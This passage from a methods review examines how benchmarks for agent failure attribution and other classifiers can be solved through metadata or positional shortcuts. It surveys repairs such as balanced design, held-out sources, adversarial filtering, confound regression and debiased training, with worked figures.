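On the original runs, the fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by about 41 points. Adding task reasoning after the error lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points, compared with 4.2 for GPT-4.1 and 9.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. The same text lowered the accuracy of the one-step word classifier, which has no information about where the reasoning stops, by only 9.0 points. This suggests that distraction from the added text is not the main reason for the judges' larger drops. As a control, Xu and Gao added the generic sentence to the steps before the error, which leaves the stopping point in place, and the fine-tuned judges' accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

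The follow rate alone would not have revealed this. If the fine-tuned judges had learned to choose the last step with reasoning, their answers should have moved to step 30, but at most 8.4% did. The rest of their lost answers moved to other steps after the error, mostly towards the end of the run. With the generic sentence, every answer that the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B lost moved to the step immediately after the error, where the original reasoning had stopped and the added sentences began. Xu and Gao also report the change in accuracy because a model can depend on a clue without following it when the clue moves.

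Residual accuracy is also uninformative here because the stopping-point rule misses only one run and the word classifier misses none. That leaves almost no runs on which a judge could outperform these baselines.

The experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned judges learned only this shortcut. With task reasoning added, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still scored 64% to 69%, above GPT-4.1's 54.7%. It may have learned to recognise faulty steps, or the wording that the word classifier uses. Paraphrasing the faulty step left Qwen3-8B's accuracy unchanged, but the word classifier still found 95.8% of the paraphrased errors, so the paraphrases had not removed the wording clue. The smaller model's accuracy collapsed almost completely, which is much clearer evidence that it depended on the stopping point. All these results come from one agent and one way of inserting errors.

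### A strong result from one step at a time

A month later, in *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) described a method that scores each step from its words, short character sequences and overlap with the task description, without using the other steps. It found the faulty step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text runs in Who&When Pro, and in 86.8% after the researchers removed the task descriptions and masked the content words. Duan and colleagues present the method as a better way to diagnose failures. By Xu and Gao's reasoning, its results are also evidence that most of the benchmark's errors can be found without checking one step against another.

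The method did much less well on failures that agents produced on their own, finding 27.1% of them in the TraceElephant benchmark and 37.5% in CatchBench. Inserted errors may carry clues that natural ones lack, but other differences also put the method at a disadvantage. TraceElephant's runs average 27 steps, compared with only six in Who&When Pro, and it has only 218 failures in total for training and testing.

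A test on unfamiliar agents is more direct. Duan and colleagues trained their method on seven of Who&When Pro's eight agent systems and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each system. Accuracy over all runs fell to 49.0%, no better than the 49.4% from always choosing the last step. When each system counted equally, the method did better, with 55.0% against 29.1% for always choosing the last step. Much of what the method learns is therefore specific to the agents it was trained on.

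Before testing, *BLADE* (2026), which introduces another attribution method, deletes metadata that reveals where the makers of Who&When Pro inserted errors. This would not remove any clues in the wording of the faulty step.

### When the mix of failures decides the ranking

AFTraj, the second benchmark in Xu and Gao's audit, contains 163 test failures, of which 108 are inserted errors and 55 are natural. A method reads each run one turn at a time and names the faulty turn when it first detects a failure. The table includes two trained classifiers, a word classifier that uses only the current turn and a probe that uses Qwen3-8B's internal activity after that model has read everything so far.

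| Method | Inserted errors found (of 108) | Natural failures found (of 55) | All found (of 163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 84 (77.8%) | 17 (30.9%) | 101 (62.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69 (63.9%) | 30 (54.5%) | 99 (60.7%) |
| Word classifier, current turn | 71 (65.7%) | 11 (20.0%) | 82 (50.3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 (48.1%) | 30 (54.5%) | 82 (50.3%) |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each find 82 errors, but only 36 of these are the same. GPT-4.1 finds 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier misses, a residual accuracy of 56.8%. They tie because the classifier finds 19 more inserted errors than GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 finds 19 more natural failures.

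The benchmark's mix also decides which method comes first. If inserted errors have weight w, the probe's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in percentage points is

lead = 13.89w − 23.64(1 − w)

This is zero when w = 23.64 / (13.89 + 23.64), or 63.0%. Inserted errors make up 66.3% of the released test, so the probe comes out slightly ahead. With a few more natural failures, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have led. The 95% interval for the crossing point runs from 38% to 92%, so the test can't reliably rank the two even at its own mix of inserted and natural failures. A developer who wants to diagnose natural failures should give them more weight, and DeepSeek V4 Pro leads on those by 24 points.

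The type of task may explain part of the difference between inserted and natural failures, because every coding failure in the test is an inserted error. Among the 68 failures in tool-use tasks, the word classifier's advantage on inserted errors shrinks from 46 points to 12.5, and the interval includes zero. But in a larger sample of 468 such failures, the words of a turn helped a classifier find inserted errors but not natural ones.

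The choice of metric can hide a difference, just as the mix can. The third benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a model can identify which agents in a group caused a failure. Always blaming every agent gets an F1 score of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%, because F1 gives partial credit for an answer that names the agents at fault along with others that aren't. GPT-4.1 names exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

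### Always naming the last step

ALFAgent's errors rarely fall in the last two steps, so a position rule fails there, but position alone can be enough on other data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle simulated customer requests for an airline or a shop. On the three sets of runs where agents mostly failed by giving up, always naming the last step as the error was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. No other method they tried on those sets did as well.

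They propose subtracting this advantage from a method's score:

positional lift = method's accuracy − accuracy of the best position rule

Each position rule picks the same position in every run, either the first, middle or last step. Researchers choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, then repeat this over many random splits. A method that doesn't score higher than this baseline hasn't shown that it can use the content of the runs.

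The high scores for the last step come largely from how Naagarajan and Streif labelled the failures. They replayed each run to find the earliest action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such an action. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, so no step was decisive, and they labelled the point where it stopped, which is nearly always at or near the end. When they scored only failures with a decisive action confirmed by replay, the position rules' scores fell to near chance.

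A negative lift on these runs is therefore weak evidence that a judge can't understand a failure. The language model Mistral-Small-24B found the labelled step in 41% of failures on one set of airline runs and 5% on another. After Naagarajan and Streif told it to name the point where the agent gave up, its scores rose to 85% and 31%. Most of its apparent errors had come from applying a different definition of the decisive step than the one used for the labels.

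They acknowledge that their labelling rule favours the last step, and they base their wider claim on benchmarks that other people labelled. On one part of Who&When, the predecessor of Who&When Pro, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. Published methods score between 12.5% and 51.6% on the same runs, so the weakest do worse than this rule, which ignores the content of the runs, and the best are more than three times as accurate.

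## How benchmarks are repaired, and whether the repairs hold

Researchers can respond to a strong metadata-only baseline by collecting the data differently, changing the split, deleting predictable items, or adjusting the data or the model.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How the classes are spread over sources, times and people | Matching covers only the fields someone thought of |
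| Splits | Which items a model trains on | A shortcut that all the sources share survives |
| Filtering | Which items remain | Easy but valid items disappear too |
| Adjustment | The features or the trained model | It can remove part of the signal or leave part of the confound |

### Drawing every class from every source

Only a change in a benchmark's design prevents the link between source and label from arising. If every source has the same proportion of each class, recognising the source doesn't help a model predict the label. Random assignment also protects against metadata fields that nobody listed, apart from chance differences, which is why EEG researchers show pictures in random order.

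Matching the classes after collection is cheaper but discards data. In the earlier two-hospital example, hospital A had 400 ill and 100 healthy patients, and hospital B had 50 and 450. Keeping equal numbers of ill and healthy patients from each hospital leaves 200 scans from A and 100 from B, and discards the other 700. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes a similar loss when researchers predict physical strength from brain data. Matching men and women on strength would discard much of the data from the strongest and weakest people, which reduces statistical power and narrows the range of strength in the training data.

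Matching also fails if it misses a relevant field, as with the books matched by publication date but not by the date they went online. Even a balanced design can fail if cross-validation unbalances the training sets, as Görgen and colleagues showed. Matching is impossible if one hospital supplied all the ill patients and the other all the healthy ones. The brain-tumour benchmark has this problem, and deleting its duplicates did not fix it. The benchmark needs healthy scans from the sources that supplied the tumour scans.

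### Holding out whole sources

A split by source, person or period tests whether a model works on groups it has not seen. *BERNN*, a study of classifiers for chemical measurements, keeps all samples from a batch on the same side of the split for this reason. Some batches are easier to classify than others, so it also repeats the test with different batches held out.

Testing a classifier on new samples from a single hospital can expose a failure that ordinary validation misses. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* describes two classifiers for detecting cancer from RNA in blood platelets. The researchers had found that samples differed by hospital, and that correcting for this lowered performance. They then collected new samples from 37 patients and 36 healthy people at one hospital. On these samples, the classifiers' AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.54, close to chance.

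The new samples were informative because both classes came from the same hospital. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* gives an example in which all the healthy volunteers come from a public data set and all the cancer patients come from the researchers' own data, so holding out either source leaves only one class to train on.

Having more sources helps only partly. Suppose hospitals A and B supply only patients, and research centres C and D supply only healthy volunteers. A model trained on A and C and tested on B and D can't succeed by recognising A's scanner. But it could succeed by recognising either the disease or something that hospitals share and research centres lack, such as a scanning procedure. We can't tell which it recognised by splitting these four sources differently between training and testing, because every hospital scan is of a patient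 and every research scan is of a volunteer.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering deletes the items that a model finds easiest to predict. Its best-known version, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a benchmark of commonsense questions. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed the algorithm and applied it to other benchmarks. It works as follows:

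1. Train a model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items.
2. Use this model to convert every remaining item into a list of numbers, its features.
3. Divide the remaining items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, on the features and predict the held-out labels. Repeat this with many random divisions.
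4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the *k* items with the highest scores, as long as their scores reach a threshold τ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than *k* items reach the threshold or the data set has shrunk to a chosen size.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI, the benchmark of premises and hypotheses, using features from the language model RoBERTa. The table compares the filtered set with a random subset of the same size.

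| | Original SNLI | Random subset | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% with the random subset. Filtering made the benchmark much harder, but it weakened the full-input model as well as the hypothesis-only one. If the three labels stayed equally common, the hypothesis-only model still achieved 52% of the full-input model's improvement over guessing without seeing the premise, down from 65% before filtering.

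RoBERTa's score also dropped partly because its own features were used to choose which items to delete. When an older model supplied the features instead, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the filtered data.

The filter removes items whose labels are easy to predict from the features, whether those features encode an annotator's habit or the meaning of the sentences. It can therefore remove items that test the intended skill along with those that can be solved by a shortcut. People's accuracy fell by 10.3 points after filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy items. In ImageNet, it kept pictures of a monarch butterfly's cocoon and of chickadees in unusual poses but removed more typical pictures of both animals, even though recognising those is also part of object recognition.

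Training on filtered data sometimes helps on other tests. HANS contains sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words and phrases. On one of its three categories, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 19.6% after training on a random third and 46.3% after training on a filtered third. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, an image network did better after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet (10.4%) than on a random 40% (8.5%), but it did best after training on all of it (20.6%).

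A filter that relies on a model can find only the regularities that model can exploit. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes an arms race in which larger models soon solve each filtered benchmark. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which was built with an earlier form of adversarial filtering, rose from 47% for the first baselines to 93%, and even a small trained model can answer most of its questions from the options alone. Hand-written filters for known regularities, such as those behind VSI-Bench-Debiased, can be more selective, but they leave unknown regularities in place.

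### An audit of MMStar

The result of filtering can be hard to judge, as it is for MMStar, the benchmark screened to exclude questions that models could answer without the images. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, 2026) tested three vision-language models on MMStar's 1,500 multiple-choice questions, with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was exactly the same in both conditions.

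Many such ties would occur by chance, because the average score of three models on a question can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To estimate how many, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results among the questions, keeping the three models' results for each question together. This preserved each model's blind accuracy and the models' tendency to succeed or fail together, but broke the link between blind and full results on the same question. Over 999 shuffles, the average share of ties was 17.0%. The real share was 3.2 percentage points higher, a difference of about 48 questions. No shuffle produced as many ties as the real data, so p = 0.001.

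The excess is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that 48 questions are answerable without their images. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 tied questions, and right both times on only 26. A question with a wrong official answer could also produce a tie, because models would tend to be marked wrong in both conditions. The audit flagged 134 questions on which every readable answer chose the same option but the official answer was different. Only human review can show which of these official answers are wrong.

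The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where models could answer from knowledge instead of the image, and there was no excess in coarse perception. This pattern is consistent with models using that shortcut but doesn't prove that they did.

The excess also depends on the choice of models, ranging from 3.6 to 7.7 points when one of the three is left out. Without images, GPT-5 nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, so its blind score partly measures how often it guessed. None of the models was trained on other MMStar questions, so the audit could also miss regularities in the questions. Degtiarev and colleagues say the small excess is consistent with the original filter having removed most non-visual shortcuts.

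### Regressing out the confound

Confound regression keeps every item but changes its features. Researchers predict each feature, such as the activity at one point in the brain, from a confound such as age. They then subtract the prediction and train the classifier on the remainder:

residual = feature − (a + b × confound)

Estimating the regression coefficients a and b from the whole data set can bias decoding. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) found that this made accuracy too low, sometimes below chance, and that repeating the regression within each cross-validation fold removed the bias.

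In the extreme case where the confound coincides exactly with the diagnosis, regression over the whole data set gives patients and controls the same average on every feature. If patients happen to average higher on a feature in the training part, they must average lower in the test part, so the classifier learns the wrong direction and can score below chance. Estimating a and b from the training items alone avoids this, but then a linear classifier has no difference between the averages to learn from. The regression has removed any real sign of the disease along with the confound, so it can't repair a benchmark in which each class has its own source.

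Regressing out a confound can also leave it encoded in the residuals. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and regression on age predicts it as 0.2 + 0.005 × age. At age 40 the prediction is 0.4, so the residual is either −0.4 or 0.6. At age 60 the prediction is 0.5, so the residual is either −0.5 or 0.5. The original feature was only a weak guide to age, but you can tell from the residual whether someone is 40 or 60. A decision tree could exploit this, though a linear classifier might not.

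Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, warn that removing confounds can leak information about them into the features. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a probable case, in which predictions of people's cognitive test scores improved slightly after the researchers removed age, sex and education as confounds. Removing information should not improve predictions, so they inferred that the procedure had leaked it into the features. They say the risk is greatest when the confounds correlate strongly with the target and there are many features.

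Controlling for the wrong variable can remove the signal itself. *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology* (Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues, 2026) examines brain maps that link the location of stroke damage to a patient's difficulties. The researchers used real scans from 183 patients but simulated the test scores, so that damage to one small sphere in the brain was the only cause of a low score.

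Without controls, the analysis linked a median of 584 voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) to the low scores. Controlling for the total volume of damage reduced this to 11. A larger area of damage is more likely to include the sphere, so volume and location are hard to separate. Controlling for age, sex or high blood pressure made no significant difference in this simulation.

When the scores were unrelated to the damage, controlling for any of the four variables increased the number of voxels with false evidence of a link. These results come from statistical maps rather than classifiers, so the numbers don't transfer to benchmarks. But Sperber and colleagues recommend justifying each control and reporting results with and without it, and that advice applies equally well to benchmarks.

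### Training a model to rely less on the shortcut

Debiased training changes the model and leaves the benchmark as it was. In product-of-experts training, researchers first train a model on the shortcut alone, such as a hypothesis-only model. They then train the main model while multiplying the two models' predictions:

combined probability of y ∝ p_shortcut(y) × p_main(y)

Suppose the shortcut model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 and the main model still gives every label equal probability. If the label is "contradiction", the combined loss is only 0.15 bits, which leaves the main model little to learn from that item. If the label is "entailment", which the shortcut model gave a probability of 0.05, the loss is 4.3 bits, so the main model has much more to learn. After training, researchers use only the main model.

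*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* applies a simpler version to SNLI. It weights each training item by roughly 1 / c^1.5, where c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence, rather than multiplying predictions as the title suggests. An item counts about five times as much when the hypothesis-only model is undecided among the three labels as when it is certain.

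Accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. The drop in agreement is hard to interpret, because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, so it is unclear how often a perfect model would agree with it.

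Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, instead deleted SNLI training items whose hypotheses contained patterns strongly associated with one label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" are labelled as contradictions. The table shows the results for ESIM, an older inference model. The patterns point to the correct label in the easy test items and to a wrong label in the hard ones.

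| Patterns removed | Training data kept | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| Over 80% predictive | 67.4% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| Over 70% | 43.8% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| Over 60% | 19.8% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 63.6% |
| Over 50% | 4.0% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |

The mildest removal raised accuracy on the hard items by 2.7 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. The strictest removal nearly closed the gap between easy and hard items, but only by making the model worse at both. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that debiasing worked unless accuracy on the hard items also rises. The test items stay the same, so another team's ordinary model can still use the old shortcut.

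### Should any single word predict the label?

Every repair requires a decision about which correlations are faults. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position for tests of language understanding. They argue that no single feature, such as a word, should carry any information about the label. With K possible labels, this means

p(label | word) = 1 / K

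A film review containing "amazing" is usually positive, so a program for sorting reviews should use the word. But "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Gardner and colleagues argue that if a benchmark is meant to test whether a model understands how words combine, the word alone should not be enough to predict the label.

They also show why larger data sets don't remove the effects of annotators' habits. Suppose positive and negative examples containing "amazing" are equally common at first, but annotators reject a negative one with probability r and choose another example. They then keep an average of 1 − r negative examples for every positive one, so the positive share is 1 / (2 − r). With r = 0.5, about two thirds of the examples containing "amazing" are positive, however much data the annotators produce.

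More data does make small imbalances easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test each word with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. With three labels and p̂ = 0.36, z is 0.6 for a word that occurs 100 times but 5.7 for one that occurs 10,000 times. In SNLI, even "for" and "to" are significantly associated with the neutral label.

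Editing items can remove these associations between words and labels, but only if the edits are balanced. According to this analysis, about half of the edits should change the label. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 43% of the edits involving the median word changed the label, and most of the associations disappeared from the edited items. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the associations stayed about as strong as before. Adding annotators helps only if their habits differ, which is unlikely when they all read the same instructions.

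Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that words can predict labels without any bias in the data. If writers negate 10% of their sentences whatever their opinion, a sentence containing "great" will be positive 90% of the time. For "great" to be uninformative, people would have to negate half of the sentences that contain it, which they don't do.

Eisenstein proposes asking whether changing a feature would change the label. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. A correlation with "pizza" is therefore a better candidate for removal, even if "pizza" and "amazing" predict the label equally well. This distinction requires knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

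*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes irrelevant features from features such as negation, which affect the label but don't determine it alone. A model should take "not" into account without answering "contradiction" whenever the word appears.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can remove too little or too much. Suppose the training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would give each phrase both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. They also point out that people need default assumptions. For example, someone who asks who the president is, without giving a year, usually means the current one.

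These objections are persuasive for words that contribute to a sentence's meaning, but they don't apply to most of the metadata shortcuts in earlier sections. A hospital's name is like "pizza" in Eisenstein's example, because scanning the same patient at another hospital would not change the diagnosis.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A repair aimed at one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this with UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a model must tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time.

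The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses when one or both cues are misleading. The middle three rows show results for a training method that gives more weight to poorly classified groups of images. This method needs labels for the cues that define those groups.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
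| With background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| With object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| With both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for one cue made the model rely at least twice as much on the other. The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoided this by training a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and learning how much weight to give each layer. But the method requires knowing the shortcuts in advance.

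The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark, and adding one to the test images raised a standard network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training to reduce reliance on backgrounds, the increase was 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the 6-point difference is three images.

Later evidence shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. In the 2026 experiments on traces of image processing, combining two remedies reduced interference from both compression and resizing. Varying the training images in several ways may help because it doesn't target just one cue. After any repair, researchers should therefore rerun the baselines for other known shortcuts as well as the one they targeted.

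### A reporting template

A short report on a benchmark and its repair could contain:

1. **Claim:** the ability that the benchmark is meant to test, and the signal that a model should need.
2. **Origin of the classes:** the number of items of each class from each source, period and group of people.
3. **Baselines:** the metadata fields or partial inputs used, the classifiers tried, and whether they trained on the benchmark.
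4. **Scores:** the majority, metadata-only or partial-input, and full-input scores, on the same split and metric.
5. **Uncertainty:** the result with shuffled labels or another suitable null, an interval that respects groups, and the range across models.
6. **Use of the signal:** the result of an evidence intervention, or a statement that nobody has run one.
7. **Repair:** what changed, how many items it removed, and human accuracy before and after.
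8. **Results after the repair:** newly trained baselines for the targeted shortcut and others, with adjusted and unadjusted scores.
9. **Transfer:** scores on new sources, with a note of whether each source contained every class.
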